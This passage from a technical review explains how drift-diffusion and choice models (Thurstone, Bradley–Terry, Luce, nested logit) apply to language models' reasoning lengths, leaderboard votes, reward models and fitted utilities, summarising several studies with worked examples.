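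Effort settings have large effects on some other models. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, the cost of GPT-5's reasoning rose nearly 30-fold from minimal to low effort and more than 100-fold from minimal to medium. Such a setting could work like the boundary in an accumulator model, which rises when people are told to be accurate. In the drift-diffusion model with s = 1, a hard problem with a drift rate of 0.5 takes 1.9 times as long as an easy one with a drift rate of 2 when the boundary is 1, and 3.0 times as long when the boundary is 2. But the order of the problems stays the same, so the correlation with human times could remain high at every setting. A better test of whether effort works like a boundary is whether raising it lengthens the reasoning by a larger factor on hard problems than on easy ones.

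Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more useful. They made 16 comparisons between easier and harder sums, such as those without and with carrying, and repeated each at three nearly identical settings. The harder sums took more tokens in 47 of the 48 cases. Extra digits or numbers also make a sum longer to write out, so carrying is a better test. Carrying made people slower on sums in digits but had no clear effect on sums in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts showed the same pattern. A general tendency to write more about arithmetic would not produce this pattern. However, finding a significant effect in one format and no clear effect in the other doesn't show that the effect of carrying differs between them.

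Training also seems to affect how closely a model's token counts track human response times. Hu and Wang describe an earlier experiment in which smaller models learned to imitate the written reasoning of models trained by rewarding correct answers. The imitators kept the form of the reasoning, but their token counts had an average correlation of 0.34 with human times, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. This suggests that imitating long reasoning is not enough to produce the full correlation.

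Hu argued in a letter that a model's reasoning text may help it produce later text without faithfully representing the computation behind its answer. Two experiments support this. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which replacing a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text did not make it worse at a formal task. In a 2024 study, strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning. De Varda and colleagues replied that the text need not be faithful for its length to reflect how much work a problem takes to solve. The experiment with dots supports their reply, because dots contain no reasoning and presumably help by giving the network more passes.

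But not every token represents the same amount of work. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) tracks the network's prediction for each token across layers and counts the tokens whose prediction keeps changing until the deep layers. The share of these tokens predicted accuracy better than the length of the reasoning did. Models also differ in how much they write. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2 consistently used the most tokens on a set of puzzles, while GPT-5 used the fewest and was the most accurate at every level of difficulty. Token counts can therefore show which problems are harder for a given model, but not which of two models reasons better.

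In a letter, Marin Dujmović objected to inferring a shared mechanism from correlated behaviour, since a bird and a car can behave in correlated ways without working alike. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation is still worth explaining, and they placed the similarity at the level of the problem (Marr's top level) instead of the procedure. A problem that takes many steps should take longer for any system that works through it step by step. The results from *Reasoning about Reasoning* fit this explanation. When GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a path connects two points in a network, its token use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. On this explanation, the correlation shows that people and models are sensitive to some of the same demands, which is a much weaker claim than that both accumulate noisy evidence.

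### Long failures and quick failures

A system might spend more time on hard problems, as people do, but differ from them in whether it spends longer on successful or failed attempts. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) reanalysed data from de Varda and colleagues to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem. The table shows the length of a successful attempt relative to a failed one, calculated from Wang's estimates.

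| Task | People | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive reasoning | 11% longer (uncertain) | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning, analysed separately | 52% longer | 36% longer |
| Relational reasoning, analysed together | 60% longer | 39% shorter |

On ARC puzzles, people's failures were quicker than their successes, while the models' failures were longer than their successes. The result for relational reasoning is unstable because each model made only five to eight errors. Wang estimated each problem's difficulty from the models' data alone when analysing them separately, but mostly from the much larger set of human attempts in the joint analysis, and this reversed the result for the models.

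The simplest drift-diffusion model predicts no difference in either group, but errors become slower, as they are for the models, if the drift rate varies between attempts. This explanation is plausible here because each model attempted each problem only once, so the comparison is between different models. A model with a low drift rate on a problem would write more than usual and be more likely to fail. These data don't show whether a single model writes more when it fails than when it succeeds on repeated attempts at the same problem.

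Differences in caution would instead make errors faster than correct answers. Suppose half the people have a boundary of 0.5 and half have a boundary of 1.5, with v = s = 1. Most errors then come from the less cautious group, and errors average 0.40 seconds while correct answers average 0.87. The human data combine different people without identifying them, so a mixture like this could explain why people's errors were quick. An accumulator can therefore produce fast or slow errors, depending on what varies between attempts, and we can't conclude from error times alone that people and models use different procedures.

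Some of these attempts don't look like accumulation to a boundary. Among people's failures on ARC puzzles, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. In some of the quick failures, people may have given up before they had enough evidence for any answer. The recorded time also includes building the grid, and allowing for the number of edits halved the difference in time between successes and failures. Even compared with successes of similar length, the models' failures contained more hesitation on ARC puzzles and, on relational reasoning, more repetition, which adds tokens but probably little evidence.

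DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning text, also wrote more when it got relational problems wrong, so this pattern doesn't require training in reasoning. It solved too few of the ARC puzzles to give a firm result on them.

### Fitting an accumulator to tokens

Almost no published work seems to fit a drift-diffusion model directly to token counts or to repeated answers from a language model. Studies of reasoning tokens mostly compare average lengths, which leaves out much of what the drift-diffusion model predicts. A proper fit would use the full distributions of token counts for right and wrong answers to the same problem. Arthur collected suitable data, with 25 runs per item for two models, but used them to calculate averages and majority answers.

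The fit should also pass a test of selective influence. Harder problems should lower only the drift rate, and asking the model for more effort should raise only the boundary. Researchers can try this even with some closed models. At the time of *Reasoning about Reasoning*, OpenAI and Google reported how many reasoning tokens a model had used, but Anthropic did not.

Han-yu Wang proposes a different experiment, which would randomly assign token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem and ask for an answer when the reasoning ends or the budget runs out. If the model is an accumulator choosing between two answers, keeps accumulating until the budget runs out, and gains evidence from each token with mean v and independent noise of standard deviation s, the proportion of correct answers at a budget of T tokens should be Φ(v√T/s). A model that is right 69% of the time with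 500 tokens should then be right 84% of the time with 2,000. If the calculation instead reveals nothing about the answer until its last step, accuracy should stay near chance and then rise suddenly.

*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that could help to tell these apart. It cuts a finished piece of reasoning at fixed percentages of its length, gives each part back to the model and records the probability of every possible answer. Researchers would need to examine individual runs, because averaging sudden jumps at different points can produce a smooth rise that looks like accumulating evidence.

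## How do choice models turn choices into scores, and where does one score per option fail?

Signal detection theory and the drift-diffusion model mostly describe tasks with a right answer, but many choices have none, such as which of two essays is better written or which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. Choice models use records of such choices to give each option a score, then use the scores to predict how often one option will be chosen over another. If one score per option is enough, 100 scores can replace separate estimates for the 4,950 pairs that 100 options form.

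### Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model

The same piece of handwriting can look better on one occasion than on another. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, therefore gave each specimen a value that varies around an average, S, with a standard deviation of σ. The judge prefers whichever specimen has the higher value at that moment. If the values follow normal distributions, so does the difference between them, and

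S₁ − S₂ = z(p) × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where p is the proportion of judgements that favour the first specimen, z is the same conversion as in signal detection theory, and r is the correlation between the two values. A judge in a generous mood may see more merit in both specimens, for example, which makes r positive.

Thurstone pointed out that the equations have no solution if r can differ for every pair, because each pair then adds an unknown as well as one observed proportion. The simplest version, Case V, sets r to 0 and makes all the standard deviations equal. The difference in scale values is then 1.414 × z(p), in units of that standard deviation. This is the signal detection formula for a forced-choice task, with the difference in scale values in place of d′. If judges prefer one specimen 76% of the time, z(p) is 0.71 and the specimens are one unit apart. Thurstone called the scale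 "at best an artificial construct", which is close to the measurement reading.

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, works with odds instead of z-scores. Each option has a score s, and the log-odds of a win are the difference between two scores:

ln[P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)] = sᵢ − sⱼ

Score differences add up along a chain of options, so the odds multiply. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, which is odds of 2.33 to 1, and B beats C 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The model then predicts that A beats C with odds of 3.5 to 1, or 77.8% of the time. It makes this prediction even if nobody has compared A with C, and a direct comparison can prove it wrong.

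Thurstone's Case V adds z-scores along the chain and predicts 78.2%. Even with 10,000 direct comparisons of A and C, the standard error would be about as large as the difference between the two predictions, so researchers usually choose whichever model is more convenient.

### Luce's rule and softmax

Luce's 1959 theory covers menus of any size. Each option has a positive strength v, and the probability of choosing option i is its share of the total strength on the menu:

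P(i) = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ

The odds between two options are vᵢ/vⱼ, whatever else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). With only two options, Luce's rule is the Bradley–Terry model, with s = ln v. In the example above, A, B and C have strengths of 3.5, 1.5 and 1, so someone choosing among all three should pick A 58% of the time, B 25% and C 17%. If C becomes unavailable, A's share rises to 70%, but the odds between A and B don't change.

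Replacing v with exp(s) turns the rule into softmax. Nothing fluctuates in Luce's rule, so it looks quite unlike Thurstone's model, but the two agree exactly for one kind of noise. Let each option's value be sᵢ plus independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). If option i has the value t, another option j falls below it with probability exp(−e^(sⱼ−t)). Multiplying these probabilities for all the other options, and averaging over the possible values of t, gives

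P(i) = ∫ e^(sᵢ−t) exp(−e^(−t) Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)) dt = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

The integral is easy because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Normal distributions don't combine this way, so Thurstone's model has no comparably simple formula for three or more options. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, motivates the Gumbel distribution as describing the largest of many random quantities, which would suit a chooser who judges each option by its best features. The economist Daniel McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, reports that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, Luce's rule holds only if that distribution is the Gumbel (which McFadden calls the Weibull).

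The same choices can therefore come from drawing an option at random, with probability proportional to its fixed strength, or from picking the option whose fluctuating value is highest at that moment. A program that samples a language model's next token could use either procedure, and no one could tell which from the output.

Softmax also doesn't guarantee that a language model obeys IIA. If the logits stay the same, forbidding one token leaves the odds between the others unchanged. But when an experimenter lists the options in the prompt, adding an option changes the network's input, so all the logits can change, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

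### What the scores leave undetermined

Adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. The unit is also arbitrary, because multiplying both the scores and the noise by ten leaves the choices the same. For the same reason, the earlier choice rule could not separate β from the difference in value. Betancourt notes that the arbitrary unit matters when several people choose. A person whose choices imply larger differences between options may care more about them or may choose more consistently.

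Chess ratings and many AI leaderboards use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If A has odds of 3.5 to 1 over C, A leads C by 218 points, but whether A's score is 1,218 or 2,218 is a matter of convention. Scores from two separately fitted leaderboards are comparable only if the leaderboards share some options and use the same unit.

### The red bus and the blue bus

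In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu objected that Luce's rule gives too large a share to options that are nearly the same. In the best-known version of the objection, half of commuters drive and half take a blue bus, and then the bus company adds a red bus that is identical except for its color. Bierlaire shows in *Nested logit models* that the standard formula now gives each option a third, so the share of commuters who drive falls from a half to a third. One would expect half the commuters to keep driving and a quarter to take each bus.

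Changing the noise to a normal distribution doesn't help. People split evenly between the car and either bus, and between the two buses, so all three options must have the same score. Any formula that uses only the scores then has to give each option a third. McFadden generalizes this argument using two bicycles and a pony, and concludes that any model that ignores how similar the options are will have this problem.

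Similarity between options can lead to wrong predictions even when people see only two at a time. Suppose children are evenly split between a bicycle and a pony, and 95% of them prefer the bicycle with a free bell to the same bicycle without one. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that 95% will prefer the bicycle with the bell to the pony. But a child who wants a pony is unlikely to change their mind for a bell. The bell decides the choice between the bicycles only because they are otherwise identical.

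### Context effects in people

The red bus is an extreme case of the similarity effect, in which a new option takes choices mainly from the options it resembles. Two other effects in people's choices also violate IIA. Suppose phone X has the better camera and phone Y the better battery.

- In the attraction effect, which Joel Huber and colleagues reported in 1982, adding a phone with X's battery and a worse camera makes X more popular. The new phone is clearly worse than X but not clearly worse than Y.
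- In the compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson reported in 1989, adding a phone with an even better camera than X's and an even worse battery also makes X more popular, because X is now the middle option.

The attraction effect is harder to explain, because the new option can raise X's share of all choices. If each option's value doesn't depend on the menu, adding an option can't raise any other option's share, even if the values vary randomly.

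A model that explains one context effect may not explain the others. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) gives a rule that produces the attraction effect but can't produce the compromise effect. The rule ranks the options on each attribute, gives them credit that falls in equal steps with rank, and averages the credit according to how much attention each attribute gets. The inferior phone pushes Y down the camera ranking, so X gains on Y. But a compromise option is second on both attributes, while each extreme is first on one and third on the other. The compromise option's share is therefore the average of the extremes' shares, so it can never be the most popular.

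Researchers often design menus to produce these effects, but IIA can also fail in menus that nobody designed to break it. In *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025) asked people which of three or four foods looked most like a target food. One handcrafted question offered a kiwi, a raspberry and a third food. More people chose the kiwi when the third food was a strawberry, and more chose the raspberry when it was a pear. To measure the effect, the researchers let each food's score vary from menu to menu. This variation was roughly a seventh as large as the spread of the scores, both in the handcrafted menus and in menus of random foods.

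A mixed group can also break IIA even when every person in it obeys Luce's rule. Suppose half the commuters prefer the car to any bus by 9 to 1 and the other half prefer any bus to the car by 9 to 1. With one bus, the car gets 50% of trips. With two buses, the car gets 82% in the first group and 5% in the second, or 44% overall, while each bus gets 28%. The odds of the car against the blue bus have risen from 1 to about 1.5, although no individual's odds have changed. Corrêa and colleagues found no clear sign of such a mixture after removing one unusual participant, but their test could have missed a mild one.

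### Three ways to allow for similarity

In Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects (1972), the chooser picks one aspect at random, with a higher probability for more important aspects, and drops every option that lacks it. The chooser repeats this until one option is left. If "private" and "no need to park" are equally important to a commuter, picking "private" leaves only the car, while picking "no need to park" leaves both buses, and the commuter then chooses between them by colour. The car keeps its one-half chance of being chosen, and each bus has a one-quarter chance.

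The nested logit groups similar options into nests and gives each nest a dissimilarity, λ, between 0 and 1. Within a nest, the model divides the scores by λ before applying softmax, which magnifies their differences. The nest's strength relative to the options outside it is (Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/λ))^λ. If the car and both buses have a score of 0, the car has a strength of 1 and the nest of buses has a strength of 2^λ, so the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ). This share is 33% when λ is 1, as in Luce's rule, rises to 41% when λ is 0.5, and approaches 50% as λ approaches 0.

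Thurstone's equation already allowed for a fix, which is to let the noise in the options' values be correlated. If two options have the same standard deviation σ and their values have correlation r, the difference between their values has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − r)). When r is near 1, as it should be for two nearly identical buses, the noise almost cancels, and an option with even a small advantage is chosen over the other nearly every time. A third option whose value varies independently still competes with the better of the two. McFadden considered this the most promising flexible model in 1976, but computing its probabilities was impractical for more than four options.

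All three repairs solve the red bus problem, and correlated noise and the nested logit also make choices between near-copies more decisive. None of them can produce the attraction effect, because adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

### Leaderboards and reward models

AI developers use the Bradley–Terry model in two important places. The first is leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns the votes into one score per model.

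Developers also use it to train chatbots. They ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt and train a network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, the training makes the observed preferences as probable as possible under

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Another method, direct preference optimization, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model but keeps the same formula. (Researchers also fit utilities to language models' own preferences, which requires those preferences to be stable.)

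Because the zero point is arbitrary, adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. The comparisons therefore can't show that an answer with a score of 3 to one prompt is better than an answer with a score of 2 to another.

### Votes between related models in Chatbot Arena

A company may release several dated versions of one language model, or a large and a small model of the same generation. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether one score per model works within such families, using 1.8 million votes that people cast on 129 models between April 2023 and August 2024.

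Llama 3 70B beat its smaller relative Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 head-to-head votes, leaving out ties. Their results against the same other models implied only 60.3%. To measure this effect across the leaderboard, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier, k, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds of a win = k(sᵢ − sⱼ)

They fixed k at 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for each kind of relationship. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57% and one of 70% to 76%. The main analysis left out ties and any pair with fewer than 50 other votes. The last column comes from a smaller set of votes on newer models, from April to July 2025.

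| Relationship | Pairs | k (95% interval) | k in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.17 |

The effect was larger for more closely related models, as both the nested logit and a model with correlated noise predict. In a nested logit, k is 1/λ, so λ would be 0.73 for versions of one model. If the noise for unrelated models is uncorrelated, the three multipliers correspond to noise correlations of about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. Psychologists had already found in the 1960s that people tell similar options apart more decisively.

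The 2025 votes were too few to establish each multiplier separately, but together the multipliers differed clearly from 1. Arena often compares a new model with its predecessor just after release, so Bakshi and colleagues also checked whether the timing of the votes could explain the result in the main dataset. The multipliers barely changed when they gave each model a separate score for every week, so timing couldn't explain it. Unrelated models released within two weeks of each other had a k of 0.99.

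The size of the effect depends on how one counts ties, particularly for versions of one model. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Near-copies often give equally good answers, but when voters prefer one, they pick the better model more often than the scores predict. A choice model that treats ties as a separate outcome lowers the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.21. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides, as Arena does, gives 1.19 for versions, 1.10 for sizes and 1.06 for other models from one lab.

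Similar wording predicted the effect better than similar meaning. In the 2025 votes, knowing whether two models were related added almost nothing once the analysis included how similarly their answers were worded, though it still added something in the 2024 votes. Both results are correlations and don't show that similar wording causes the effect, because the reasons related models write alike may also affect the votes in other ways.

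Shared noise within a single vote is only one possible explanation. Voters may want different things from a chatbot, and related models may satisfy the same voters. Related models may also do well on the same kinds of prompt. Giving every model a separate score for each of 20 topics did not reduce the multipliers, which is evidence against a simple version of this last explanation, but prompts still vary a great deal within a topic.

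This failure hardly affects the leaderboard. Accounting for the relationships between models moved no model by more than 8 Elo points or three places, and no pair of related models changed order. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated models, so votes between related models have little influence on the ranking.

This matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. On votes held back from the fitting, the ordinary scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to zero. This error is smaller than a k of 1.37 might suggest, partly because most related pairs share only a lab. Bakshi and colleagues also simulated a company that collects 3,000 votes on a new version. If the votes compare it with unrelated models, the estimated win rate against the old version is typically off by 2.7 percentage points, and most of this error would remain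 however many such votes the company collected. With 3,000 direct votes between the two versions, the error is 0.9 points.

Correcting the scores is less reliable than collecting direct votes. The multipliers reduced the error on held-out votes from the same period, but they tended to overcorrect when Bakshi and colleagues applied them unchanged to newer models. Any improvement in the predicted odds was too small for the test to confirm.

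It is also unclear whether reward models have the same problem. They compare answers to a single prompt, and two answers from the same chatbot are often near-copies. In a large set of human preferences between summaries, pairs from the same model had a k of 1.17, but only 1.02 in the part of the data that the original developers used for training. Judgements were also less decisive when the summaries were more alike, the opposite of the Arena result. Bakshi and colleagues call this test inconclusive.

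### A three-answer test with language models as judges

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can test the product rule but not the effect of adding a third option. To test that effect, Bakshi and colleagues had eight language models answer 200 Arena prompts, then had four other models pick the best of two or three answers.

The test compared two kinds of three-answer menu. Both contained an answer from one model and an answer from an unrelated outsider. The third answer came either from a relative of the first model or from another unrelated model about as strong as that relative. Under IIA, the odds of choosing the first model over the outsider should be the same on both menus. If the relative acts like a red bus, it should take choices mainly from the first model, which would lower those odds.

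When the researchers combined the choices from all prompts, the outsider's log-odds rose by 0.10 on average (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), and they rose for all four judges. The effect is small compared with a case where three answers are equally good and the relatives are perfect substitutes. The outsider's odds would then double, which is a rise of 0.69 in log-odds.

Within individual prompts, the average rise was only 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. Two judges each showed a clear rise of 0.12, while the estimates for the other two were slightly negative. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, so combining prompts can break IIA in the same way as combining the two groups of commuters. The combined result is therefore weak evidence that a judge treats two similar answers as substitutes.

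Evidence from people is also limited. In an older dataset, 1,396 people rated two to four answers on the same screen. Their choices showed a clear red-bus effect for only one pair of related models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1. The Arena votes show that the product rule fails for human voters, but nobody has shown that IIA generally fails when people choose from larger menus of chatbot answers.

### When the option list changes

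Some companies sell models that choose from a list. A bank might send a customer's message with a list of possible requests, such as "card lost" or "transfer failed", and get back a probability for each request. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) made almost 300,000 calls to one such model, Jev, in a preregistered test of whether the odds between two options change when the list changes.

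For each text, they took the right label and Jev's highest-rated wrong label, then added a third option. They analysed the odds only for texts where both original labels had received at least 5% of the probability, which was about a quarter of the texts. Jev gives slightly different probabilities when given the same question twice, so they repeated every call and subtracted this noise from the measured shifts.

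Every kind of added option changed the odds. Adding an unrelated news topic to the banking labels typically shifted the log-odds by about 0.2, even though the topic received at most 0.1% of the probability. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer and moved the log-odds towards the right answer by 0.10 on average. This is a similarity effect, whereas an attraction effect would have favoured the wrong answer.

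A paraphrase of the wrong answer is the closest equivalent to a red bus. The right answer had an average probability of 66% before Rajput and colleagues added the paraphrase. Luce's rule predicts a fall to about 49%, and elimination by aspects predicts no change. The observed probability was 64%, much closer to the second prediction. But elimination by aspects also predicts that the wrong answer and its paraphrase will split the remaining probability equally, and the paraphrase got only about a third of it. For Jev, a paraphrase therefore acts as a partial substitute for the original wrong answer.

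As unrelated labels were added to two relevant ones, the typical shift in the log-odds grew from 0.26 for a list of four to 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. Long lists of unrelated options also shifted the odds away from the right answer.

Two smaller models help explain these results. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then normalises the scores, so it should follow Luce's rule. Adding an option shifted its log-odds by only 0.01 to 0.03. The shift was 0.70 to 1.10 for a version of Qwen that is given the whole list in its prompt. Jev's shift is between the two, which suggests it also scores the options together, though Rajput and colleagues had no access to its internals.

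Obeying Luce's rule isn't an advantage in itself. On the difficult texts, Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 75% with two options to 58% with 255, most of them unrelated, because every extra option took a share of the probability. Jev's accuracy fell only from 73% to 63%. A model that takes the whole list into account can adjust its scores when two options mean the same thing or most of the list is irrelevant.

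The failure matters little to a customer who needs only the best answer. On the banking texts, adding one option that wasn't a paraphrase changed Jev's first choice in only 5% to 6% of cases and barely changed overall accuracy. The failure matters more when the customer acts on the probabilities themselves. Suppose the bank handles a message automatically whenever the top probability is above 70%. A shift of 0.3 in the log-odds changes a probability of 70% to 63% or 76%, and a shift of 1 changes it to 46% or 86%. If the bank adds new categories without resetting the threshold, it may handle the same message differently even though none of the new categories applies to it.

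The bank could instead ask Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option. This almost eliminated the shifts, but picking the option with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than choosing from the list. Rajput and colleagues recommend using the list to choose an answer and the separate questions to get scores that can be compared between lists.

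## Do language models have the stable preferences that a fitted utility implies?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked large language models which of two events they would prefer, and fitted a choice model to the answers. They concluded that the models have coherent value systems, including some values that their developers would not have chosen. Later studies have tested whether the fitted utilities describe anything beyond the answers to such questions.

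### A utility for every outcome

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. In each prompt, they presented two outcomes and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used a program to choose which pairs to ask about, favouring pairs of outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. They asked about each chosen pair in both orders and usually ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

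They then fitted a Thurstonian model in which each outcome's value has its own mean and standard deviation and varies independently of the others. A language model's choices form a cycle if it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If it chose at random between every pair, a quarter of all triples would be cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Larger models also chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices more accurately.

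In a harder test using gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, more capable models valued each gamble closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. A ranking gives only the order of outcomes, so this result is some evidence that the distances between them on the fitted scale mean something. But a model could partly match this result just by placing every gamble somewhere between that gamble's best and worst outcomes.

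The newest models in the study dated from 2024. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used new sets of real-world tasks and measured revealed instead of stated preferences. It also found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. It describes a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues in which revealed preferences were only moderately coherent.

*Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o seemed to value one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, to the utilities of different numbers of lives in each country, then found the numbers at which two countries had equal utility. If a is the same for both countries, a rate of ten to one requires a gap of only 2.3a between the utilities of equal numbers of lives.

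Suppose a is 0.2 and every outcome has a standard deviation of 1. The model would then favour the Japanese life over the American one 63% of the time, but it would also favour saving ten people over one from the same country only 63% of the time. A high exchange rate can therefore come partly from insensitivity to numbers, so the rate alone doesn't show how strong the bias is. How far this applies to GPT-4o depends on its fitted curves.

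### Order, wording and indifference

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" regardless of which option was listed first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as indifference that the prompt gave the model no other way to express. As evidence, they show that the utilities fit better after averaging over the two orders, which turns "always A" into 50–50.

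A constant bias towards "A" would explain the same pattern. Suppose a model's preference for the car adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever label the car has, while the bias adds 4 to the log-odds of "A". The model then chooses the car 99% of the time when it is listed first and 5% of the time when it is second. The average is 52%, which looks like indifference, but without the bias the model would choose the car 73% of the time. Averaging the choices across the two orders would improve the fit under either explanation. To recover the preference exactly, an experimenter would have to average the log-odds of choosing the car instead.

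Leaving out a "no preference" option creates the opposite risk. A model with no preference still has to choose, and if some trivial feature of the text makes it pick the same option every time, the result looks like a firm preference.

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities stayed similar when they changed the language, punctuation, phrasing or labels, or placed a long software task before the question. The utilities correlated highly across these changes, but the checks covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A high correlation over widely different outcomes is also weak evidence that close comparisons are stable, because a small change in wording could reverse their order. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise a similar concern in *Randomness, Not Representation* about surveys of language models' cultural values, which they consider unreliable.

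### One ranking or several?

The Thurstonian model treats every inconsistency as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests that assumption by analysing choices made with the same prompt and order of options. The preferences still violated transitivity in a structured way, so differences in prompt or order can't fully explain the violations.

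A mixture of rankings could produce such violations. Suppose a model answers a third of the time from the ranking A, B, C, a third from B, C, A and a third from C, A, B. It will then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Each ranking is transitive, but no single set of scores can reproduce the choices. The violations are compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, because cycles can be rare and still be more common than noise around one ranking would predict.

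The choice of comparisons also affects how coherent a model looks. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses seven-step ladders of outcomes. It points out that a model may order the steps of one ladder correctly, for example by always preferring more money to less, without having a stable view of what money is worth relative to other things. The study therefore also compares every step with 30 statements from outside the ladder.

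Numerical answers have a similar problem. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay for each of two items. The difference between the two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. The researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. These were judgements about other people, though, and a model that judges someone else's preferences poorly could still have consistent preferences of its own.

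### Do preferred outcomes work as incentives?

If a program always picked the longer description, its choices would never form a cycle and a utility model would fit them almost perfectly, but this would not show that the program was trying to bring about the events it picked. A good fit shows that the choices follow a ranking based on some feature of the options. We need other evidence to show that the ranking guides what the system does elsewhere.

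Mazeika and colleagues took a step in this direction by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But these questions still elicit a stated preference, just without the labels "A" and "B".

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman ran a more demanding test. They fitted separate utilities for seven models in four domains: countries, religions, animal species and government policies. The fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won.

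In each of 8,400 comparisons, a model wrote two texts, one when promised an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one when promised an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three language models chose the better text without seeing the promised outcomes. The table also shows three tests of whether other changes to the prompt affected quality. The last column converts the win rates to d′ using the forced-choice formula from signal detection theory.

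| Prompts compared | Win rate of the first | 95% interval | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 0.04 |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 1.04 |
| "World-class" against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 0.40 |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% | −0.34 |

The preferred outcomes had no reliable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort improved quality in 25. Even the top of the interval for preferred outcomes corresponds to a d′ of 0.13, about an eighth of the plea's effect.

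Zhou and Ackerman also checked several other explanations. If the incentives were too weak, larger gaps in utility should have had larger effects, but they did not. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than having nothing at stake. The models had room to improve, because the plea for effort produced texts that easily beat those from the ordinary prompt, while texts written for a high-ranked outcome were no better than the ordinary ones. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

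The result still doesn't show that the models have no preferences. A human translator might have strong political views yet do equally good work for every client, and developers may have trained models to behave the same way. The models wrote worse texts for harmful causes, which is evidence that they aren't completely indifferent to the cause, but training against harmful requests could also explain this. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, because of the cost.

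They also describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advice and refusals are choices, so they resemble the original questions more than essay quality does. A fitted utility may therefore predict what a model recommends without predicting how much effort it puts into a task.

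### Testing the axioms with portfolios

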